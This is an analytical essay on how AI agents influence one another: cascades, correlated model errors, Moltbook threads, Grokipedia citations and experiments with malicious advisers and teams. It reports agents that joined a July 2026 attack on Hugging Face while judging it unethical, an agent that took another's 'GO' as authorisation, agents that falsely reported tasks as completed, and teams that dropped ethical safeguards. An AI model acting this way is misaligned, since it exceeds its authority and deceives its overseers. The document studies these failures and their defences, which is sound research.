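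Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed a small version of this problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Language models repeatedly edited programs that decide whether an action is authorised, and the edited programs passed every initial test. The researchers then added a rule under which permission could also depend on a decision made elsewhere. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 allowed unauthorised actions. In the paper's example, the optimised program saves time by storing an earlier permission decision. The original programs remained correct because they checked the current permission, a source of outside information, at every request. A sealed society would have neither the new tests nor the live permission records.

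A more limited claim about decay also holds, at least in the simplest models. If every part of a sealed society keeps changing and the agents retrain only on samples of their own output, they will lose rare content, and their expected distance from human values will not shrink. Refusals are particularly at risk because agents that seldom send each other dangerous requests get little practice in refusing, and nobody outside checks the effect.

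The word "every" matters here, because a society could keep its first model frozen and use it to screen everything the others produce. The frozen model's judgement would not decay, although the evolving agents might learn to write harmful outputs that it fails to recognise. The trilemma's proponents could reply that a society with a frozen part is not fully self-evolving. That would save the claim, but only by excluding the most obvious safeguard by definition. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator and systems that also rewrite their own standard of success. The argument for decay is much more persuasive for the second kind, because nothing keeps their standard fixed.

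## How AI systems that consult one another come to agree on errors

A loop can also form among systems whose weights never change. If one chatbot reads another's answer before replying, and a third reads both, an error can reach all three within minutes. Each repetition makes the error look better supported. This can happen when a system miscounts its evidence, but also when all the systems weigh every answer correctly.

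### Double counting

A report that is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the odds were even before the report, they become two to one in favour, a probability of 67%. Two more reports of the same strength, each based on its own observation, raise the odds to eight to one, or 89%. But if those two reports are copies of the first, the odds stay at two to one.

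An AI system that reads three web pages often can't tell whether they are independent reports or copies of one source, because models can easily paraphrase the same source in different words. The error from counting copies as independent reports grows quickly with the number of copies. If each independent report doubles the odds that a claim is true, a system that starts at even odds and miscounts ten copies this way will put the odds at 1,024 to one.

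In a closed loop like that of the mushroom guides, A's own claim comes back to it through B and C. If A treats the returning claim as a new report of the same strength, its odds that the claim is true rise from 2:1 to 4:1. After six trips around the loop, the odds are 128:1, so A is more than 99% certain on evidence that justifies 67%.

### Information cascades

Agents that avoid double counting can still agree on an error if they see one another's answers but not the evidence behind them. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own information and follow those who decided before them.

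In a simple model, agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three, and each sees all the earlier answers. The first agent follows its own evidence. The second does too, if we assume that an agent follows its own evidence when the odds are even.

If the first two agents say yes, their answers together favour yes by four to one. If the third agent's own evidence favours no by two to one, yes is still ahead by two to one, so the third agent says yes. It would have said yes whatever its evidence, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its answer. The fourth agent is then in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it.

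The first two agents are both right with a probability of 4/9 and both wrong with a probability of 1/9. When they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

The group's error rate of 20% is lower than a single agent's 33%, but it is no lower for a thousand agents than for ten. If the thousand agents had shared their evidence instead of their answers, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

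Agents that account for how a cascade forms can escape it easily. They treat the consensus as only two pieces of evidence, so they will switch after one public measurement that favours the other answer by more than four to one. An agent that counts every answer as independent evidence calculates odds of about a million to one after twenty matching answers, and the same measurement will hardly affect its confidence.

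### Averaging opinions

Agents in a discussion can revise their views many times, unlike agents in a cascade, which answer once. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including its own, and the weights stay the same from round to round.

Three agents might discuss whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. A initially puts the probability that it is safe at 90%, while B and C each put it at 30%. A gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and each of the other two opinions a weight of 0.1. B and C each give A's opinion a weight of 0.4 and their own a weight of 0.6. The table shows their opinions in per cent, and the last column covers the case in which A's opinion never changes.

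| Round | A | B and C | B and C if A never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 78 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 85.3 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 89.6 |

When all three agents listen, they settle on 70%. A's starting opinion accounts for two thirds of the result, and B's and C's for a sixth each. A plain average would have given 50%. A has more influence only because the others give it more weight than it gives them, and it may have had no better evidence than they did. The model also has double counting built in, because B and C average in A's opinion again every round even though A has learned nothing new about the mushroom.

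If A never yields, B and C end up with A's opinion. For a listener that gives A a weight of w and its own opinion the rest, the distance from A's view after t rounds is

dₜ = (1 − w)ᵗ · d₀.

This distance shrinks to zero for any weight above zero, but slowly when the weight is small. With w = 0.05, about 5% of the original distance remains after sixty rounds. Agents that never hear A directly also come to share its view, as long as a chain of listeners connects them to A and no other agent refuses to change its view. If two agents with different views both refuse to change them, the rest settle somewhere in between.

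An agent that never changes its opinion can also lead the group to the truth. If A's opinion were a reliable laboratory result, the same arithmetic would bring the whole group to it, because the model treats a fixed opinion the same way whether it is right or wrong.

### Conventions in groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested how language models influence one another in a naming game. Their program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a population. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions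 of Llama.

With every model, the agents came to agree on a single letter, though no one had told them to agree as a group. Populations of 200 also did. The agents mostly repeated a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept a successful letter after their first interaction 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time.

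A small asymmetry in how agents copied their partners tilted whole populations towards the letter M, even when the individual agents seemed neutral. Without any history, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but by its third interaction it chose M 56.3% of the time. After two failures, an agent copied its partner's latest letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q.

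A developer who tested single agents without a history would have found no bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must also test alignment in groups, which seems right. But the researchers used meaningless letters and left conventions about gender or race to later work, so the size of any such effect on ethical behaviour is unknown.

The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, like the agent that never yields in DeGroot's model. The share of such agents needed to overturn an established convention was 2% for one convention among Llama 3 agents (a single agent in a population of 48) and 67% for one among Llama 2 agents. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

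DeGroot's model predicts that a single stubborn agent will eventually bring all the others to its view. In the experiments, populations with too few stubborn agents settled into a mixed state instead. This is probably because an agent must choose one letter and cannot move slightly towards another, and because a single odd encounter soon drops out of its short memory. A group of language models can therefore be more or less resistant to a stubborn member than simple averaging would suggest.

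Critics have argued that such results are hard to tell apart from data leakage, in which the models may reproduce what their training text contains about similar games. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Leakage could plausibly explain why the agents converge at all, but less easily why they favour M over Q.

In the naming game, any name is right if the players agree on it, so copying a partner is sensible. The experiment shows how easily models form a shared habit, but it can't show that a model would give up a correct answer to agree with the others.

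### Debates and shared mistakes

Developers sometimes have several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Such a debate can help if one model's good argument persuades the others, but it does harm if the models simply conform.

If three models each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. Before any discussion, all three agree on 28% of the questions, and they are right on 77% of those. If the odd one out always joins the majority, they agree on every question after the discussion but are still right only 65% of the time. The discussion is then no more accurate than a simple vote, and the user can no longer tell from the models' disagreement which answers are doubtful.

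This calculation is still too optimistic, because different models tend to make the same mistakes before they ever consult one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

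Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But even unrelated models agreed more when they were more accurate, so replacing weak models with strong ones from different companies may not make a group's errors more independent. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

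When two models tend to give the same wrong answers, a user who compares their answers can rely less on their agreement. If both models are right on 60 of 100 questions and both are wrong on 20, and they choose their wrong answers at random from three options, they will agree on about 7 of those 20. An answer they share is then right 90% of the time. If they instead agree on 60% of their joint errors, a shared answer is right 83% of the time.

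Some of this agreement comes from flawed questions. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six more. Flaws in the test caused at least some of this near-unanimity. However, the 160 questions make up just over 1% of the benchmark, so they probably don't explain most of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

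More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right on more than 99% of yes-or-no questions.

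Comparing voting with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because weaker models make the vote less accurate and the best model can be identified only by checking the answers. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and voting often failed to select the correct answer.

Shared errors can also affect who gets a job. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Independent random rankings would have left out only about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would have rejected them too. But if the models underrate an applicant for the same bad reason, that applicant can't expect a fairer assessment from the next employer.

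### An invented religion on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them every few hours to read the forum and perhaps post. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper that proposed the trilemma, presents conversations from the forum as evidence that isolated groups of agents come to share false beliefs and lose their safeguards.

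Wang and colleagues use the term "consensus hallucination" for cases in which agents confirm one another's fiction until it becomes a shared belief. Their main example of a false belief is Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans. One agent proposed it, set up a section of the forum for it and wrote its scriptures. Other agents announced that they had joined and began to add their own doctrines.

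Their most worrying example is a thread called "Destruction of Human Civilization", in which an agent set out steps towards that end. Not every agent supported it at first, but the later participants neither objected nor reported it. Some justified their agreement as academic or hypothetical, and some added details to the plan. In another thread, agents praised a post that urged AI systems to free themselves from human control and called on others to join.

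These accounts assume that the agents acted on their own, which is doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by Wiz researchers that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. The forum's operators had left its database unprotected, and the news site 404 Media found that this let people post directly as any agent. In the two weeks Li studied, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

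Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from a person will make the intervals less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Li classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

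Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the platform, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

Li used an outage on the forum, Moltbook, to check the method. The forum was offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a far higher share than in the forum as a whole. This is good evidence that agents with irregular timing had attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate what an agent writes.

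Irregular timing also had no significant association with promotional language or with the profile of an agent's owner. Li takes this to mean that each measure captures a different kind of human influence, but it could also mean that timing is a weak measure of that influence. The 54.8% is therefore best read as a rough estimate. It matters more for the religion that people could easily have started it and that nobody has shown that they didn't.

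Crustafarianism was also small. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its section of the forum, in a dataset with 27,269 agents. Wang and colleagues describe the religion as a "cultural identity shared by the entire community", but such an identity would surely have drawn more posts and subscribers. Hostility towards people was also rare, at 0.47% of posts, while 9.92% were friendly.

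The lack of objections is better documented than the religion's popularity. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents almost never used the forum's downvotes and finds no evidence that they enforced its norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), which covers 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, does find some attempts to enforce norms, but endorsements were more common and most comments were neutral. It also finds that 18.4% of the posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act.

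Some of the threads Wang and colleagues selected also support milder readings. When an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others joked but also warned against using the key and advised replacing it at once, which is what a security expert would recommend. One agent replied to a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly praising the "architecture" and asking how it would handle heavy traffic. That looks more like a bot posting a stock comment than an agent changing its mind.

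A language model that joins a fictional religion may just be continuing the fiction. To find out whether it had adopted a false belief, researchers would have to ask it about the religion outside the thread and compare its answers with those of an agent that had never seen the thread. To test the dangerous thread, they could show the same post to some agents with approving replies beneath it and to others without them. If agents approved more often when they saw others approve, that would be evidence of a cascade. The selected threads show only that approving replies can accumulate with few objections, at least on a forum where people can write some of the replies.

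### The July 2026 attack

An incident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence that agents influence one another. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had begun communicating without permission joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, concludes from the agents' recorded reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought helping the group's work would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

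The agents correctly judged that the attack was unacceptable and took part anyway, so better evidence about the facts might not have stopped them. This was not a cascade in the economists' sense, because they didn't take one another's behaviour as evidence that the attack was acceptable. Many had the same goal, so it is hard to say how much of their behaviour was due to the group. But METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which self-interest alone would not explain.

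### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

Chatbots can influence one another through the pages they cite, even without exchanging messages. The best-documented case involves Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok writes and edits the articles. Readers can suggest corrections but can't make them.

In January 2026, the Guardian tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 relied on the encyclopedia Grokipedia. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, the model cited it nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not when the Guardian asked it to repeat well-known misinformation, for example about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In one answer, it cited Grokipedia and repeated debunked claims about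 the historian Richard Evans' work as an expert witness in the trial of David Irving. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on subjects such as Scottish ales.

A test of a dozen or so chosen questions can't show how common this is. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* gives figures from Ahrefs, which ran 13.6 million prompts. ChatGPT referred to Grokipedia in about 263,000 answers (1.9%) and to the English Wikipedia in nearly 2.9 million (21%). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports fewer references to Grokipedia from other services, including about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot and two from Perplexity.

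The marketing firm Profound found a far smaller share, between 0.01% and 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Ahrefs measured the share of answers rather than citations, but even with ten citations per answer, its figure would still be about ten times as high. Analysts say that chatbots use Grokipedia mostly for niche factual queries, so the difference may arise because Ahrefs' prompts include more of those than ordinary conversations do.

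*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), published in October by the marketing site Everything-PR, gave newer Ahrefs counts of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. These counts may not cover the same services or prompts as the earlier ones, so they don't show whether the share has grown.

Such citations can do the most damage on niche subjects. Thousands of independent pages cover a famous event, so an error on one of them will stand out, but an obscure dispute may have only a handful of sources. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all base the same answer about that dispute on one Grokipedia article, a user who consults all three still has only one source.

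The documented part of this process is a chain in which Grok writes an article and ChatGPT repeats it. The Indian Express calls it a self-reinforcing feedback loop, but for that, Grok would also have to write or revise articles using text that other chatbots had taken from Grokipedia. This could easily happen if people published those chatbots' answers on the web, but none of the reports documents a claim completing the loop. Human knowledge also entered at the start, because xAI copied or adapted many of the first articles from Wikipedia.

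Grokipedia may since have become less able to correct its errors. Mike Masnick's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026), a Techdirt post, describes a Lawfare investigation which found that the encyclopedia stopped processing suggested corrections in April 2026. The investigators submitted a simple update, that SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June. It remained "in review" alongside identical requests from other users, some made the day after the sale. While corrections are stuck, Grokipedia resembles the agent in DeGroot's model that never changes its opinion. Chatbots that cite it can pass on its errors, and readers who spot them can't get them corrected at the source.

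## Whether a constrained system can stay reliable on input from less constrained ones

A system can follow its ethical rule perfectly and still cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, if another system supplies the facts it applies the rule to. One agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how this can happen. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's recorded reasoning from OpenAI's report. The agent first concluded that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as the missing authorisation and ran the code. It may have been looking for an excuse, but its stated rule did not change.

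### What constraints depend on

Developers can constrain what a system says, what it does or how it weighs outcomes. A system that opens the gates of a dam, for example, might get its information about the river from other systems with weaker constraints. A constraint on speech might forbid it to tell the public that the river is safe when it isn't. To obey, it has to know whether the river is safe. Some constraints on speech, such as a ban on slurs, need no such information because they apply to the words themselves.

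A constraint on action might forbid the system from ever opening the gates while people are in the riverbed, but it has no effect if the system treats the riverbed as empty.

A constraint on weighing outcomes depends on more premises still. Suppose the system may release water only if the benefit B is more than ten times the expected harm:

B > 10 · p · H,

where p is the probability that the release sweeps someone away and H is the harm if it does. Let B be 5 and H be 100. If p is really 2%, the right-hand side is 20 and the system must keep the gates shut. If an adviser puts p at 0.4%, the right-hand side is only 4 and the system opens them. A developer could double the weight on harm from 10 to 20, which would block the release at 0.4%. But an adviser that wanted the release would then only have to report 0.2%.

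A mathematical proof that a system behaves ethically doesn't ensure that it will do so when its input is false. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) verifies that a model of a robot's "consequence engine", which evaluates the likely outcome of each possible action, selects actions that keep people safe whenever it can. The method assumes that someone else has already set suitable ethical priorities. It also can't guarantee that the engine's predictions are accurate, so a robot with false information about where people are standing may choose the wrong action even if its selection process works as verified.

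### False facts, omissions, menus and framing

The simplest way for an adviser to defeat the dam's rule is to report that the riverbed is empty when it isn't. The adviser need not be malicious to do this. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, who gave AI agents email, persistent memory and access to a computer's files. In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. A false report about the riverbed could at least be caught with a camera.

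An omission is harder to catch. The adviser might describe the water level and weather accurately but not mention that a school party is having lunch downstream. The dam system could verify every sentence of that report and find no error. To discover the omission, it would have to ask about visitors.

An adviser can also bias a decision through the options it proposes. If it proposes three release times, all in the afternoon when the riverbed is busy, a system that weighs outcomes will choose the least dangerous, even though a release at night might have endangered nobody. An absolute rule protects people better here, since a system following it would reject all three times, provided it knows people are on the riverbed.

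Finally, an adviser can frame a case so that it seems to fall outside the rule. The dam's rule covers "releases", so the adviser proposes a "gate test". While preparing their experiments, Robinson and colleagues found that some models refused to look for an illegal download of a video game but agreed when the researchers presented the task as a game.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) measured how wording affects agents that can pursue their goals by harmful means. Their misalignment rate was 44.2% when the prompt only implied the goal and 70.3% when it stated the goal explicitly. Asking the agents to reason as utilitarians, who judge actions by their overall benefit, raised the rate from 70.3% to 98.7%, and an appeal to virtue ethics raised it to 92.9%. A framework based on rules, supposedly a firm constraint, lowered it only to 65.6%. The results suggest that asking agents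 to weigh outcomes makes harm easier to justify. However, these phrases were part of the agents' own prompts, so the same words from an adviser might have less effect.

### An adviser with blind spots

Suppose the dam system receives 1,000 proposals for releases, 100 of which would break its rule. It relies on an adviser that flags 70 of those 100 and no others. The system rejects the 70 and accepts the other 930, of which 30, or 3.2%, break the rule.

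The system has rejected every proposal it identified as forbidden. A developer who compared each decision with the information the system had at the time would find no mistakes. Training the system to follow its rule more strictly would not help, because the 30 violations look exactly like permitted releases.

A further check can help if it catches violations the adviser missed. An independent check that catches 80% of the remaining violations removes 24 of them and leaves 6 among 906 accepted proposals, or 0.7%. A check that misses the same violations as the adviser removes none of the 30. It might still do well in a test, because it would catch 70 of the original 100 violations.

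Real checks will often fall in between. One that catches 80 of the 100 violations might catch the 70 that the adviser catches and only 10 of the other 30. That would leave 20 violations in 920 proposals, or 2.2%, over three times the rate with the independent check. A developer should therefore test a check on cases that the adviser has already passed. Different AI models tend to share errors, so a check by another model may well miss some of the same violations as the adviser.

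False alarms limit how strict the check can be. If the independent check also rejects 5% of the 900 permitted releases, it stops 45 of them along with 24 forbidden ones. Nearly two thirds of its rejections are then mistakes, and the dam's operators may be tempted to switch the check off. The rate of violations also doesn't measure how much damage each one does. An honest adviser misses forbidden releases more or less by accident, while a malicious one could pass the 30 that would do the most damage.

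### Experiments with malicious advisers

Robinson and colleagues tested how often good models follow bad advice. They gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, three kinds of task. In one, the model had to find a safe download of a game among websites that carried viruses. In another, it had to pick the best of four online listings for the same item, one of which was a scam. In the third, it had to choose which of four code changes would repair a security flaw without adding new ones.

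The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers gave it the right answer and instructed it either to help or to mislead the agent. They told the agent that the suggestion came from an external adviser, but not which instruction the adviser had received.

Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. Under malicious advice, Gemini's score fell least, by 27.8 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell most, by 48.3. Claude's fell by 75 points on the web task but only 10 on the code task. Models that did well on a task without advice were not significantly more resistant to malicious advice on that task.

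The models could often tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked. On a scale from −1 (an action that defeats the task's purpose) to 1 (the best possible action), they rated the malicious adviser's proposals at −0.47 on average and the benevolent adviser's at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted it naively instead.

They tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that the recommendation might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", which keeps the adviser's arguments away from the decision. One model call extracts the adviser's recommended action. A separate call rates that action without seeing the advice, and another chooses an action independently. A formula then decides between the two actions. The table combines the average results, given as percentage-point changes in the share of tasks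 solved compared with no advice.

| Protection | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning in the prompt | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

Robinson and colleagues write that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice, but these averages don't support that. With the harness, the agents did about as well as with no adviser at all. The formula explains why. The harness starts with a trust of 0.5 in the adviser, and after a rating v of the first recommended action, trust becomes

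0.5 + v · |v| / 4.

If the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when this trust exceeds the model's success rate on such tasks. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the rating v must be at least 0.89, far above the average of 0.54 for good advice. The harness will therefore seldom let the adviser overrule the model in a task with a single decision. Trust can build over a longer task, but a user who wants expert advice on one important decision would benefit little.

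Whether the harness is worthwhile depends on who gives the advice. Based on the averages in the table, it does better than no protection when fewer than about 68% of advisers are benevolent. A company that controls its advisers could reasonably do without it, but an agent that reads public message boards probably could not.

The experiment had only four web tasks and ten of each other kind, so the differences between individual models are uncertain. It also measured whether the agents completed a task safely, not whether they kept to an ethical rule. A model might resist more strongly if the adviser recommended something openly cruel, though the advisers in the dam example would be unlikely to do that.

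*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) found that agents in a simulated New York immediately resisted malicious advice more than 90% of the time, yet remained highly susceptible overall. Repetition could explain part of this. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% chance of rejecting each bad suggestion has only a 35% chance of rejecting ten in a row.

### Groups with a few bad members

An adviser can also influence a system through its behavior. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 agents based on Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly judged a security alert. Each agent could escalate the alert to a person or dismiss it, and each remembered its last five encounters with other agents. The researchers then replaced some agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

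In one borderline case, three committed agents made the nine honest agents 21.1 percentage points more likely to dismiss the alert. In a similar case, the honest agents' average probability of dismissal was 61% with two committed agents, 66% with four and 68% with five. An agent that judged this alert alone, with no history, dismissed it about 34% of the time. Some of the gap between that rate and the group's came from interaction among the honest agents, so it does not measure the committed agents' influence alone.

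A clear rule seems to have held up better. When the prompt said that nobody may dismiss an alert if a required record is missing, a single agent followed the rule almost perfectly. Six committed agents that merely dismissed the alert influenced the others about as much as single-agent tests predicted. When they also gave persuasive reasons, dismissals rose, and a forecast based on the group's earlier behaviour was off by 3.9 points. This is a favourable case for the constraint, because the rule was unambiguous and the prompt itself stated that the record was missing, so the agents did not need an adviser to tell them.

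Letting the honest agents see one another's reasons had mixed effects. In the borderline case with three attackers, it removed the rise in dismissals. In another test with six attackers, it made the agents less responsive to the attack but more willing to dismiss the alert when there was no attack. They reached a sustained majority for dismissal 39 rounds earlier on average than agents that saw random words instead of reasons, so honest explanations can evidently spread a lenient standard as well as a strict one.

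The influence mostly faded after the researchers replaced the attackers, even when the attack had lasted 30 rounds. This fits the agents' short memory, whereas training can leave a trait in the weights. However, as in the naming game, the prompt encouraged conformity by rewarding agents for matching a partner and penalising them for differing. All the group experiments also used one small model.

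Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested larger models in games where players can cooperate or exploit one another. A player with an ordinary prompt faced either two others like itself, or one benevolent player and one the researchers had told to win by any means, including lying. Before and after each game, the player answered yes-or-no questions about its attitudes. The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with Machiavellian statements, which approve of manipulating people.

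| Model | Ordinary opponents | One malicious opponent | System prompt repeated | Prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The malicious player had a strong effect on Llama, a moderate one on DeepSeek and almost none on the other two. Reminding a model of its system prompt before every turn made matters worse in all four, though only trivially for gpt-oss. Restating attitudes the model had shown before the game, such as a belief in treating people kindly, helped a lot.

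Chang and colleagues think the prompt fails because it leaves out these unstated attitudes. A simpler explanation is that the prompt began by telling the model it was a competitive game player, so each reminder encouraged competition. Repeating a prompt that contained an ethical rule might work much better. Also, the scores come from a questionnaire, and a model that agrees with ruthless statements after a ruthless game won't necessarily mistreat a customer.

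### When every member has the same constraints

A group can also lose a constraint when none of its members is malicious. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared one copy of a model with a team of copies on 12 business tasks, most of them based on real US enforcement cases. In one task, a consultancy had to raise a regional bank's profits, and discriminatory lending was one lucrative way to do it. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, scored the proposals from 0 to 1 against the published principles the company uses to train its Claude models.

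In the consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 lower on ethics and 0.55 higher on business value than a single copy. Part of the difference arose because a single copy refused more often, but over three quarters remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

In the transcripts, a manager agent divided the job into narrow pieces, and the agents that made financial projections or searched the web did not consider the ethics of the whole job. Opus 4.1 usually added fixed safeguards against misinformation when it wrote a news recommendation system alone, but teams almost never did. Some agents with a broader role raised objections by email, but the others ignored these agents and then stopped writing to them. The agent that assembled the final proposal therefore received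 messages mainly from agents that had no objection.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working in a team shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating sepsis patients. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the penalty stayed at 0.14. Teams of the two GPT models in the study showed no comparable penalty, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

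Shen and colleagues also varied the membership of 90 consulting teams. When more of a team's agents had ordinary prompts and fewer had prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics, the team's ethics score rose and its business score fell. Team structure mattered much less. A developer who wants to protect a constraint should therefore focus more on which agents are in the team than on how it is organised, and should write the constraint into each delegated task.

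### Checking advice versus producing it

Some people argue that a constrained system can safely use an unconstrained one because checking an answer is easier than producing one. It takes a long time to find the combination of a safe but only a moment to try one that someone suggests. The constrained system could let the unconstrained one search freely and accept only the results that pass its own test.

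Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people who depend on experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if the layperson can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anybody in the right place can see it. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after the repair. By observing many such results, a novice can establish that an expert has knowledge the novice lacks.

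This is a good argument for tasks whose success is easy to see. But the owner of the air conditioner can feel only that the room is cool, which it would be even if the mechanic had released a harmful refrigerant into the air during the repair. One successful trial may be enough to confirm that a solution works, but confirming that it breaks no rule requires excluding every way it might, including ways nobody has thought of. Solutions from a highly capable adviser can therefore be very hard to check for harm, even when it is easy to see that they work.

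The opposing view is that a system can't check a claim if it can't tell that the claim needs questioning. Hardwig (1985) gives the philosophical basis in *Epistemic Dependence*, arguing that a layperson may be unable to carry out an expert's inquiry, assess its evidence or even understand it. The right questions will expose a few obvious frauds, but confirming that a doctor is incompetent generally requires knowing what doctors know. Consulting other experts about the first one helps, but the layperson then depends on them too.

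Hardwig thinks it is often more rational to defer to an expert than to form a crude opinion of one's own, as long as one has good reason to believe that the expert has made the necessary inquiry. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's claim that a layperson who defers has no evidence for the belief itself, but agrees that experts depend heavily on one another. Hardwig's defence of deference is incomplete for a constrained AI system, because an adviser with weaker limits may inquire thoroughly and still leave out what it found about the people downstream.

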